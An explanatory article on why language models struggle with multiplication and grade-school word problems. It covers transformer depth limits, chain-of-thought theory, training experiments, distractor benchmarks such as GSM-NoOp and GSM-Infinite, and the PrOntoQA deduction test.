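To multiply 123 by 456 on paper, a pupil works out nine products of single digits, shifts them into columns and adds them up. Adding the same two numbers takes only three single-digit sums. Multiplication creates many more intermediate results, so the benefit to a model of writing them down is easier to see.

### What each digit depends on

Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that 123 has a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and 456 has b₀ = 6, b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 4. Column k of the answer collects the products of all pairs of digits whose positions add up to k:

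sₖ = sum of aᵢ·bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

The column also receives a carry, rₖ₋₁, from the column to its right (zero for the units). The last digit of the total goes into the answer as cₖ, and the rest becomes the next carry:

- cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, the remainder after division by 10
- rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down

| Column | Digit products | sₖ | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
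|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 3·6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| k = 1 | 3·5 + 2·6 | 27 | 1 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| k = 2 | 3·4 + 2·5 + 1·6 | 28 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| k = 3 | 2·4 + 1·5 | 13 | 3 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| k = 4 | 1·4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The product of 123 and 456 is 56,088. Its final 8 depends only on the 3 and the 6. The 0 in the middle depends on all six digits, because its column adds the most products and also receives a carry from the columns to the right. The leading 5 depends on all six digits too, but a rough estimate such as 120 × 460 = 55,200 is usually enough to get it right, while the middle digits have no such shortcut.

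Small models' mistakes reflect this. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four, with room to output only the answer. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so it usually got the approximate size of the product right. Products with more carries were harder at almost every length.

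Wen and colleagues' account of addition errors, in which noise pushes a carry over a boundary, does not extend to multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products, it fit worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Carries are also much larger in multiplication. For example, the tens column in 99 × 99 adds up to 170, which carries 17.

When Qwen3.5-2B got a tens digit wrong, however, the wrong digit was usually even if the correct digit was even, and odd if it was odd. This was true of 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, whereas random wrong digits would match about 44% of the time. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models (about 68% and 70%) and absent in Llama and Gemma. It would make sense if the network stores numbers on dials of different periods, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, and the two-step dial, which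 tracks odd and even, is more reliable than the ten-step one. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models to check.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer gathers information from the tokens so far through an operation called attention. Within one forward pass, a layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a network with 40 layers can perform only about 40 sequential stages of calculation. A longer input increases the number of values processed in parallel but not the number of stages.

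Writing a token gets around this limit because the model feeds the token back into its first layer on the next pass. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of written steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it writes. It builds on an earlier result that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length and whose components can take majority votes.

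| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Includes any task of tracking which of a fixed set of states a process is in |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm solves in that kind of time |

The table applies to a slightly idealised transformer, and the gaps between some of its rows depend on widely accepted conjectures. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more directly that, with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T components can. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² single-digit operations, so a chain of thought can express it.

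For some arithmetic, written steps are also necessary. Feng, Zhang and colleagues studied expressions that mix all four operations and brackets, with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot give the answer directly for expressions of every length, unless its width grows faster than any power of the length. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a related class, NC¹, as most researchers believe. If the model simplifies the expression one operation at a time and writes down each result, five layers of constant width are enough for any length.

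*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied the best average accuracy that a model can reach in a fixed number of passes, because a theorem about solving every input doesn't rule out that a model without written steps is right nearly all the time. In one task, the model reads a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements, and has to name the single rearrangement that results. On long sequences, a model limited to a fixed number of passes cannot do noticeably better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each item solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128 items. When the researchers erased the written results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60.

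A network can compute the digit products of two numbers in parallel, because they do not depend on one another. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can write the product of two n-digit numbers directly. Its width has to grow with n², and it has to store its internal values with enough precision, such as 32 bits each. At a low fixed precision, such as 4 bits, the required width grows faster than any power of n. So at ordinary precision, there is no proof that a model must write out steps to multiply.

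### Expressible and learnable

These theorems concern networks with ideal weights, which training may not find even where they exist. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that transformers do much better with written steps even on problems they could in principle solve without them, including multiplication.

Their explanation is based on sensitivity, the number of input symbols that would each change the answer if flipped. The extreme case is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Flipping any symbol changes the answer, so the sensitivity equals the length of the string. According to earlier work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, a transformer can represent such a function only with finely balanced weights, and training rarely finds them for long inputs. Amiri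 and colleagues show that multiplication is also highly sensitive. Written steps help because each one depends on only a few symbols. For parity, the model can write whether the count so far is even or odd, and update this after each symbol.

Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols to see how many of these steps the models could leave out. The models still succeeded with only every second or third step, but not with much larger gaps. The researchers also proved that the chain for multiplication must grow at least in proportion to the length of the numbers. The proof does not contradict the direct method of Feng, Yang and colleagues, because it covers a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position at a time.

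A model that writes out its working can still fail if a single step is too large. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network with about 10.6 million parameters that learned to split a product into parts. For 983 × 43, the working begins (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3), and the parts are 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. The network usually got the parts right, including the zeros. The format then required it to add all of them, up to nine in the largest problems, in one line without subtotals. The network failed at this step so consistently that it scored 0.0% on multi-digit products, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly.

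The paper attributes this to a lack of layers. That may be correct for a six-layer network, but Feng, Yang and colleagues proved that some transformer of constant size can add any quantity of numbers directly. The network may not have learned to do so. Either way, writing subtotals would replace the hard step with additions of two numbers, which the network had already learned to do.

### Written multiplication in 2023

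In early 2023, leading language models could not reliably multiply three-digit numbers. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of these products right and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest, which involved two five-digit numbers. Each test used 500 problems. The researchers set the temperature to 1, so random sampling may have caused some of the errors.

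"Faith and Fate" represents each problem as a computation graph to study the failures. Each value in the calculation is a node, with arrows coming from the values used to compute it. In the graph for 7 × 49, the digits 7 and 9 lead to 63, which splits into a 3 for the answer and a carry of 6. The digits 7 and 4 lead to 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. Reasoning depth is the length of the longest path through the graph, or the number of steps that must happen one after another.

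Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the working gave the same result, and so did continuing the training long after its scores had levelled off. The extended training cost $50,000 without the working and $40,000 with it. The model had also learned shortcuts that a statistical analysis of the problems predicted. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, and the first digit can often be guessed from their first digits, so these two digits need the least calculation.

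The graphs also allowed the researchers to classify the errors in the written working. Suppose that a model working on 7 × 49 starts with 7 × 9 = 56 instead of 63:

- The 56 is a local error, meaning an invalid step from correct inputs.
- If the model carries the 5 and writes 28 + 5 = 33, the 33 is a propagation error, because the calculation is right and an input is wrong.
- If it writes 28 + 5 = 34 instead, the 34 is a restoration error. The value is correct, but it does not follow from the line before.

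The scheme has no category for a fresh miscalculation from wrong inputs that gives another wrong value, such as 28 + 5 = 35.

Both GPT-4, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the trained GPT-3 got nearly all of the early nodes right, but the share of fully correct nodes fell steeply towards zero at greater depths. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, so much of the false working followed validly from earlier mistakes. When the model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size that the training had left out, the working still contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised some products from its original training data.

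Dziri and colleagues also proposed a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step, and let c be an upper limit on the probability of getting back to a correct value after a mistake. In a calculation that repeats the same operation, the chance of being right after n steps then satisfies

P(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c)·P(n − 1) + c

As n grows, the upper limit on P(n) approaches c/(c + ε), which is about 9% when ε is 1% and c is 0.1%. Dziri and colleagues expected c to be very small because a wrong input would lead to the right output only by luck. But a model that checks its working and corrects its errors does not depend on luck, and if c were 9%, the limit would be 90%. The argument therefore applies to a model that never corrects itself, and it does not show that ε must stay at 1%.

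Later models do much better, some without written working. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested thirteen models on 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. They switched reasoning off, showed ten solved examples without working and asked for an immediate answer. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%.

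Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it scored 90.6%. For GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, they could not supply the start of the answer to stop the model from writing other text first.

Few published studies have tested reasoning models on multiplication alone while giving them room to write out their working. Mohsenvand's October 2026 comparison included some multiplications, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got all of them right.

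### Removing the steps during training

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied why ordinary training so often fails at multiplication, a task that a transformer can in principle do directly. They used a network small enough to analyse in detail, with two layers of four attention heads each, and trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, about one in a thousand of all possible pairs. All numbers were written in reverse, with the units digit first. Each digit of the answer therefore depended only on its own column and earlier ones, so the network did not have to predict carries from later columns.

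The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- Ordinary training used only questions and answers. The network got about 81% of the individual digits right, but less than 1% of the complete answers. Training for more than four times as long did not help, and neither did a network with twelve layers.
- In the second method, the examples at first included written working. For 12 × 34, this would be 48 + 360, with the running total 408. After each pass through the training data, the researchers removed another eight tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The final network wrote just the answer and was right 100% of the time.
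- The third method used no written working. Alongside the answer, the network had to predict the total of each column from its own internal values. These totals are sₖ + rₖ₋₁, or 18, 28, 30, 16 and 5 in the example of 123 × 456. This network reached 99%.

Bai and colleagues found that the ordinary network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and later the hundreds digit, but never the four digits in between. To see what each answer digit depended on, they changed one digit of the question at a time. In the network that had learned from shrinking written steps, the middle digits of the answer depended on all the digits that should affect them, while in the ordinary network some of these dependencies were missing. Probes also recovered the column totals much more accurately from the network that had learned from shrinking steps.

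While the successful network read the question, each attention head in its first layer picked out one digit from each factor and stored information about their product at the current position. For example, at the position of b₂, one head read a₁ and b₁ and another read a₀ and b₂. When the network wrote an answer digit, heads in the second layer read the products needed for it from the positions where they were stored. The hundreds digit, for instance, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry from the columns before. Bai and colleagues compare this arrangement to a tree, with the digits as leaves and each answer digit as a root. The network had learned to store its intermediate results at existing positions, so it no longer had to write them as new tokens.

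It also stored digits in a regular pattern. The even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits formed another, parallel to it, so a single direction separated even from odd. The ordinary network had no visible pattern. A network with the pentagon structure could plausibly confuse two even digits more easily than an even and an odd one. Qwen3.5-2B did this, but nobody has shown that it uses the same structure.

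The third method tests the explanation. If the ordinary network failed because it did not keep track of column totals, training it to do so should solve the problem, and it did. But the extra signal also gave the network more information about the calculation in general, so this result does not prove that only the totals were missing.

The result of under 1% applies only to small networks with ordinary training on a limited set of problems. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after ordinary training, and several models tested by Baherwani and colleagues scored even higher. Outsiders do not know how GPT-5.5 learned to multiply, and its training data may well have included a lot of worked arithmetic.

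### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, calls the dependence of each digit on distant inputs a "mirage" that appears when the numbers are written in one long row and a network with a fixed number of layers processes them. He rejects this dependence as the reason multiplication is hard. In long multiplication as taught in schools, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

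To demonstrate this, he trained a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their values by the same rule, each using only its own value and those of the cells next to it. The numbers are binary, and the cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢ·bⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, so that products with the same place value meet in the same row. Each cell in the first column also handles carries by keeping the remainder after division by 2 and passing the rest to the next row.

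For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four starting products are 1. The first column, with the units first, changes as follows:

1. 1, 1, 0, 0 at the start
2. 1, 2, 1, 0 after the other two products arrive
3. 1, 0, 2, 0 after the first carry
4. 1, 0, 0, 1 after the second carry

Read from the other end, the last line is 1001, or 9.

A small neural network with 321 parameters learned this rule from grids for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The training examples were single steps from random stages of a calculation, so the network had to learn the rule and could not memorise whole problems. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, whose products have about 2,467 decimal digits, and made no errors in any test. Each test at the longer lengths used 50 pairs of numbers. The calculation took about as many steps as the numbers had bits. After every step, the system rounded each cell to a whole number,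 which removed small inaccuracies before they could build up.

Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including three small transformers with 6,625 parameters each. He reports that all five learned to predict a single step with 100% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the step to multiply numbers longer than those in training. This matters for written reasoning because a model that performs a single step correctly may still be unable to carry out a procedure made of such steps.

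The comparison has two weaknesses. First, one of the five networks processes only one cell at a time, and one of the transformers receives no information about position. Neither has the information needed to identify neighbouring cells, so they probably could not have learned a rule that moves values from one cell to the next. Second, the longer calculations also used larger grids, and Wei suggests that the change in size disrupted the transformers' attention patterns. The test therefore does not separate the effect of repeating a step from the effect of a larger grid.

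The automaton's input already contained every digit product, arranged so that simple diagonal moves would bring together those with the same place value. The network therefore learned to line up the products, add them and carry, but not to multiply digits. Wei tested only binary numbers. Decimal columns have larger totals and would need a more complicated rule, though he expects it to remain local.

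The two papers conflict less than Wei's criticism suggests. Bai and colleagues explain why a particular kind of network fails when it has to produce the answer without written steps. Wei shows that a different layout and many repeated steps make the same task easy. In both cases the middle digits of the answer depend on many digits of the question, but in Wei's automaton the information reaches them through a long series of short moves, which Wei does not count as long-range dependency. The standards for success also differ, since Bai and colleagues tested only four-digit numbers, while Wei tested numbers hundreds of times longer than those in training.

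Bai and colleagues keep the transformer and add a training signal, while Wei would choose a layout to suit the task and then a network to suit the layout. He regards chain of thought as a partial correction, because it provides more steps but still leaves the numbers in a single row. A model that writes out long multiplication has only a small calculation to do on each line, but it has to find the right digits among everything it has written, whereas the automaton's inputs are always in the neighbouring cells.

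## Word problems with changed numbers and irrelevant details

The addition and multiplication tests gave the model the calculation to perform, but in a word problem the model has to work out the calculation from a description of a situation. It can therefore do all the arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong answer because it chose the wrong calculation.

The standard collection of such problems is GSM8K, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. It has about 8,500 grade-school problems, of which 1,319 are for testing. The problems use only the four basic operations, and most take three or four steps. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day.

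By 2024 the best models got about 95% of the test questions right. But the questions were public, so the models might have seen them in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote new versions of the questions in *GSM-Symbolic* to find out how much the scores depended on the exact wording and numbers.

### From questions to templates

The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. In one of the original questions, 31 of 62 toys are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls, and the solver has to find the number of bouncy balls (14). Each variable has a range of permitted values, and extra conditions ensure, for example, that a division gives a whole number. The researchers filled in each template 50 times, which gave them 5,000 questions, or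 50 sets of the same 100 problems.

The tests covered 21 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight solved examples and asked for a step-by-step solution. Scores varied between question sets, although the required reasoning was the same. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers had more effect than changing the names. Twenty-two of the 25 models had lower average scores on the new versions than on the original 100 questions, although GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.1 points.

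Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied the number of clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call:

- At $0.60 a minute throughout, the call costs $36.
- If the rate drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes, it costs 6 + 25 = $31.
- If the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, it costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24.
- If bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it costs $18.

The second version corresponds to the ordinary template. The table shows average accuracy for some of the models.

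| Model | Original 100 | One clause fewer | Ordinary template | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 85.9% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Adding clauses to a problem adds arithmetic, but arithmetic errors explain little of Gemma2-9b-it's decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its written solutions, and 97.1% were correct even with two extra clauses. If arithmetic errors were the only problem and occurred independently in each equation, a solution would need about 30 equations for 58% of the answers to be wrong. The most complicated phone call problem takes about seven. Most of the failures must therefore come from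 setting up the wrong calculation.

### The smaller kiwis

A further set, GSM-NoOp, adds a remark that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. (In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.) In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he did on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The reasoning model o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both solved it as follows:

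1. Sunday's kiwis: 2 × 44 = 88
2. Without the five smaller ones: 88 − 5 = 83
3. Total: 44 + 58 + 83 = 185

The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The arithmetic in all three lines is right, so a calculator would not have caught the mistake. The second line is the invalid step, because small kiwis still count and nothing in the question removes any. It is a context inconsistency in Huang and colleagues' classification, since 83 conflicts with the question's statement that Oliver picked double Friday's number. The third line is a propagated error because it uses the 83.

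The same thing happens with other kinds of remark. In one question, Liam buys school supplies whose listed current prices add up to $291, and a remark mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, models also tended to turn any mention of a discount into a multiplication.

Every model did much worse on these questions than on GSM8K. Phi-3-mini got 18.0% right, GPT-4o 63.1%, o1-mini 66.0% and o1-preview 77.4%. The widely quoted "65%" drop is Phi-3-mini's drop in percentage points. GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview about 18. Reasoning training did not reliably help, since o1-mini lost 29 points.

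Examples in the prompt did not help the models in the main comparison much either. Their accuracy stayed low even with eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. Two of these models were also given other questions with such remarks, solved correctly without using them, and neither improved. Some weaker models, however, did much better with the solved versions of the same question.

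### Pattern matching and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" rather than reason logically. On this view, a model subtracts the small kiwis because similar remarks in its training problems usually called for subtraction. The claim reached a wide audience through coverage such as the Los Angeles Times' *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think* (2024).

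The first objections were statistical. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores and pointed out that some variation between sets is inevitable. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of only 3.0 points. This is less than the simple calculation predicts, probably because all 50 sets use the same templates.

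Ivanova and colleagues also found that 21 of the 25 models, tested individually, showed no statistically significant difference between the original questions and the new versions. Three did worse on the new versions and one, Llama3-8b, did better. Two of these four results are doubtful. For both Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse, the original results list exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as for the model's instruction-tuned version. This looks like a copying mistake in the table. Taken together, the models showed a weak tendency to do worse on the new versions.

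In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the differences are not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve it nearly every time, whatever the names, so a model of reasoning should not assume a fixed chance of success. This is a fair description of an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't settle whether a model that sometimes falls short is matching patterns or making occasional slips.

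The new versions also used larger numbers, which made them harder for reasons unrelated to understanding. In the toy problem, the template allows between 100 and 500 toys in total, so it can never produce the original 62. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the new questions are larger overall. They reran 20 of the open-weight models and compared each template with its own original, which makes small differences easier to detect. Eight models showed a significant change, but for four of them it was no longer significant after allowing for the size of the numbers. Learned patterns remained the only explanation they could find for just two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B.

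None of this explains the kiwi problem. Ivanova and colleagues found the drop on GSM-NoOp significant for every model they analyzed, and Długosz and colleagues did not test it. However, Ivanova and colleagues noticed a difficulty for the pattern-matching account. Most of the models shown did not benefit from seeing eight solved versions of the same question, even though these offer a perfect pattern to copy.

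*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) found that the internal values of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, go through four stages at the point of answering. By layer 22 the names and objects of the story are no longer detectable, by layer 36 the model has selected the operations, at layer 40 the numbers appear, and the remaining layers compute the result. For Janet's eggs, the second stage would correspond to the plan (x − y − z) × u, before the model fills in 16, 3, 4 and 2.

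Irrelevant remarks disrupted the model's choice of operations. When Qu and Gomes strengthened the output of attention heads that counteracted the wrong plan, the model solved about half of the problems it had failed, without retraining. These results fit the kiwi solution, where the numbers and arithmetic are right but the plan includes an unnecessary subtraction. They also suggest that a model can follow an orderly procedure for the whole problem even if it does the arithmetic by rules of thumb.

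Training can also reduce the problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained models on problems with strong distractors, and the models improved, including on kinds of problem that the training had not covered. Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that fine-tuning would help, but the fine-tuning they reported used questions with an extra relevant clause.

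### Whether the remarks are irrelevant

Another objection is that the added remarks may be relevant. A person who hears about five undersized kiwis may well wonder why the speaker mentioned them. Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so outsiders cannot check how many are ambiguous.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt in March 2026 to recreate the questions with irrelevant details. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant remark for each of 1,000 template questions, and 945 of the remarks were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark could reasonably affect the answer, and found only 117 that clearly could not. In one of these, Luis took three unpaid days off in February, but the question is about a later period. One rejected remark was that an item was on sale for €12 last month, which leaves two possible prices.

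GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy on the full set as models did in the original study, but on the filtered questions they lost 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Model improvements cannot explain the smaller drop for GPT-4o, because the test used its August 2024 version, so the difference must come from the questions.

If language models find the same remarks confusing, a model that filters out "ambiguous" questions may be removing the hard ones. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, although the drop was near zero on both selections. With 117 questions, a real loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

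Ambiguity also only partly excuses the kiwi answer. The question is how many kiwis Oliver has, and the text supports only 190. Leaving out the five small kiwis could be a reasonable guess at what the questioner wants, and the step would be easier to defend if o1-mini had stated that assumption. But it wrote that they had to be subtracted and gave no reason beyond their size.

People make similar mistakes. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) notes that pupils often turn a problem's numbers and keywords straight into an equation without picturing the situation. *Word problems*, a review of research on students, reports that extra information lowers accuracy because students think they should use every number. But in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, irrelevant numbers did not make problems harder for pupils in grades 3 to 6. No published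 study seems to have tested people on the GSM-NoOp questions themselves, so nobody knows whether they would do better than GPT-4o's 63.1%.

Few results are available for other recent models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on 60 school problems in Bangla, each with one to four irrelevant details. Accuracy fell significantly as the number of details increased. By March 2026, clearly irrelevant details had almost stopped lowering accuracy in the models tested, but details that could be read as either relevant or irrelevant still lowered it. None of these tests includes the models released in late 2026.

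### Increasing the number of operations

GSM8K has too few long problems to measure how accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning. Only 26 of its test questions take exactly eight operations. For *GSM-Infinite*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates problems with any number of operations. The program turns a computation graph, like those Dziri and colleagues used for multiplication, into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo.

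Some operations appear directly in the text, as in "eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes". Others are implied, as when Mary earns $20 in the morning and $25 in the afternoon and the solver has to realise that her daily total is the sum. The hardest of the three sets also requires unstated multiplications and divisions. The table shows the number of operations at which accuracy on this set fell below 50% and 10%, and the average accuracy on problems with up to 30 operations.

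| Model | Below 50% | Below 10% | Average up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | more than 130 | 94.3% |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 94.2% |
| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 40 | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 50.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 15 | 30 | 43.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6 | 17 | 21.9% |

The first three are reasoning models, and their advantage is much larger here than on ordinary GSM8K questions, where GPT-4o and o1-mini score about the same.

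In most models, accuracy falls faster as problems get longer than it would if each operation failed independently with the same probability. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at 18 operations and 10% at 30. At a constant error rate, it would have reached 10% at about 60. Zhou and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fits most models well, with accuracy staying near 100% for short problems, then dropping steeply and leveling off near zero.

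One possible reason is that the model is more likely to make a mistake in each operation when a longer problem gives it more text to search for the right values. Another is that the model reaches its output limit before it finishes. Zhou and colleagues redesigned their simplest problem set because output limits caused sudden drops in performance in an early version. Researchers cannot tell which cause is responsible by looking only at final answers.

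The program can also add statements that are irrelevant by construction. Their quantities may depend on those in the real problem, but nothing needed for the answer depends on them. Zhou and colleagues used such statements to extend the problems to 8,000 tokens and tested ten models. The models' scores, which add up accuracy over all operation counts, fell by 57% to 74%. Ambiguity cannot explain this drop, though the extra length may account for part of it. The ten models did not include DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini or o1-mini, because running reasoning models on such long problems was too slow or too expensive.

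## Chains of deduction from stated rules

The cause of a wrong answer is easier to find in deduction from stated rules than in word problems, because a program can check every step against the rules. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced a test called PrOntoQA for this purpose. Each question lists rules about categories, such as "every wumpus is an impus", gives one fact about an individual and asks whether another statement about that individual is true or false. Most of the tests use invented names, so the model cannot answer from what it knows about cats or mammals.

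A program generates each question from a chain of three to ten categories, so the correct proof is known in advance. Every proof uses only modus ponens, the rule that "every A is a B" and "x is an A" together imply "x is a B". The program also adds a rule about an unrelated category that points to the opposite answer. Without this distraction, the best model could answer almost perfectly by checking whether the property in the question appeared in the text with or without "not".

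The prompt contains eight solved examples in short, regular sentences, and the model imitates their style. A second program then translates each sentence of the model's reasoning into logic and tests whether it follows from the rules and the earlier sentences.

### Three ways to continue a proof

Here is an example of the same kind:

- Every blim is a torv.
- Every torv is a snade.
- Every snade is a quon.
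- Snades are not green.
- Florps are green.
- Dax is a blim. True or false: Dax is not green.

The proof takes three steps: Dax is a torv, Dax is a snade, Dax is not green. Suppose a model has written the first two. It could continue in any of these ways:

| Next line | Kind of step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Snades are not green, so Dax is not green. | Valid and useful | It applies a stated rule and answers the question. |
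| Every snade is a quon, so Dax is a quon. | Valid, but down a wrong branch | It applies a stated rule, but quons have nothing to do with being green. |
| Every snade is a florp, so Dax is a florp. | Invalid | No rule connects snades with florps. |

Saparov and He call a step down a wrong branch "misleading". Such a step follows from the text and contradicts nothing in it, so it is not a hallucination of any kind. The line about florps is a hallucination. If the model then wrote "florps are green, so Dax is green", that would be a propagated error.

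The scheme also records shortcuts. "Dax is a snade", written straight after "Dax is a blim", is valid but skips a step. "Every blim is a snade" is also valid, but it combines two general rules, which the solved examples never do. Saparov and He call this second kind of step "broadly valid".

### Wrong branches in 2022

In September 2022, Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 on proofs of one, three and five steps, with 400 questions for each combination of settings. Only text-davinci-002, the most capable version of InstructGPT, did better than chance. It made so few mistakes on one-step proofs that the paper omits them from its error analysis, and it also did well on three-step proofs. On five-step proofs with the rules listed in reverse order, it produced a valid proof 54.5% of the time. The paper describes this as chance level, although guessing would produce correct true-or-false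 answers half the time, not valid proofs.

On the five-step questions about invented categories, the paper reports these shares of steps:

- 93.2% valid by the rule in the examples
- 2.4% broadly valid
- 5.9% invalid

These add up to 101.5%. The paper also gives 93.2% as the share of steps that were valid, useful and skipped nothing, which would leave no room for wrong branches. At least one of the figures must be wrong, but on any reading about 19 out of 20 steps were valid. For shorter proofs, the paper charts the results without stating the shares.

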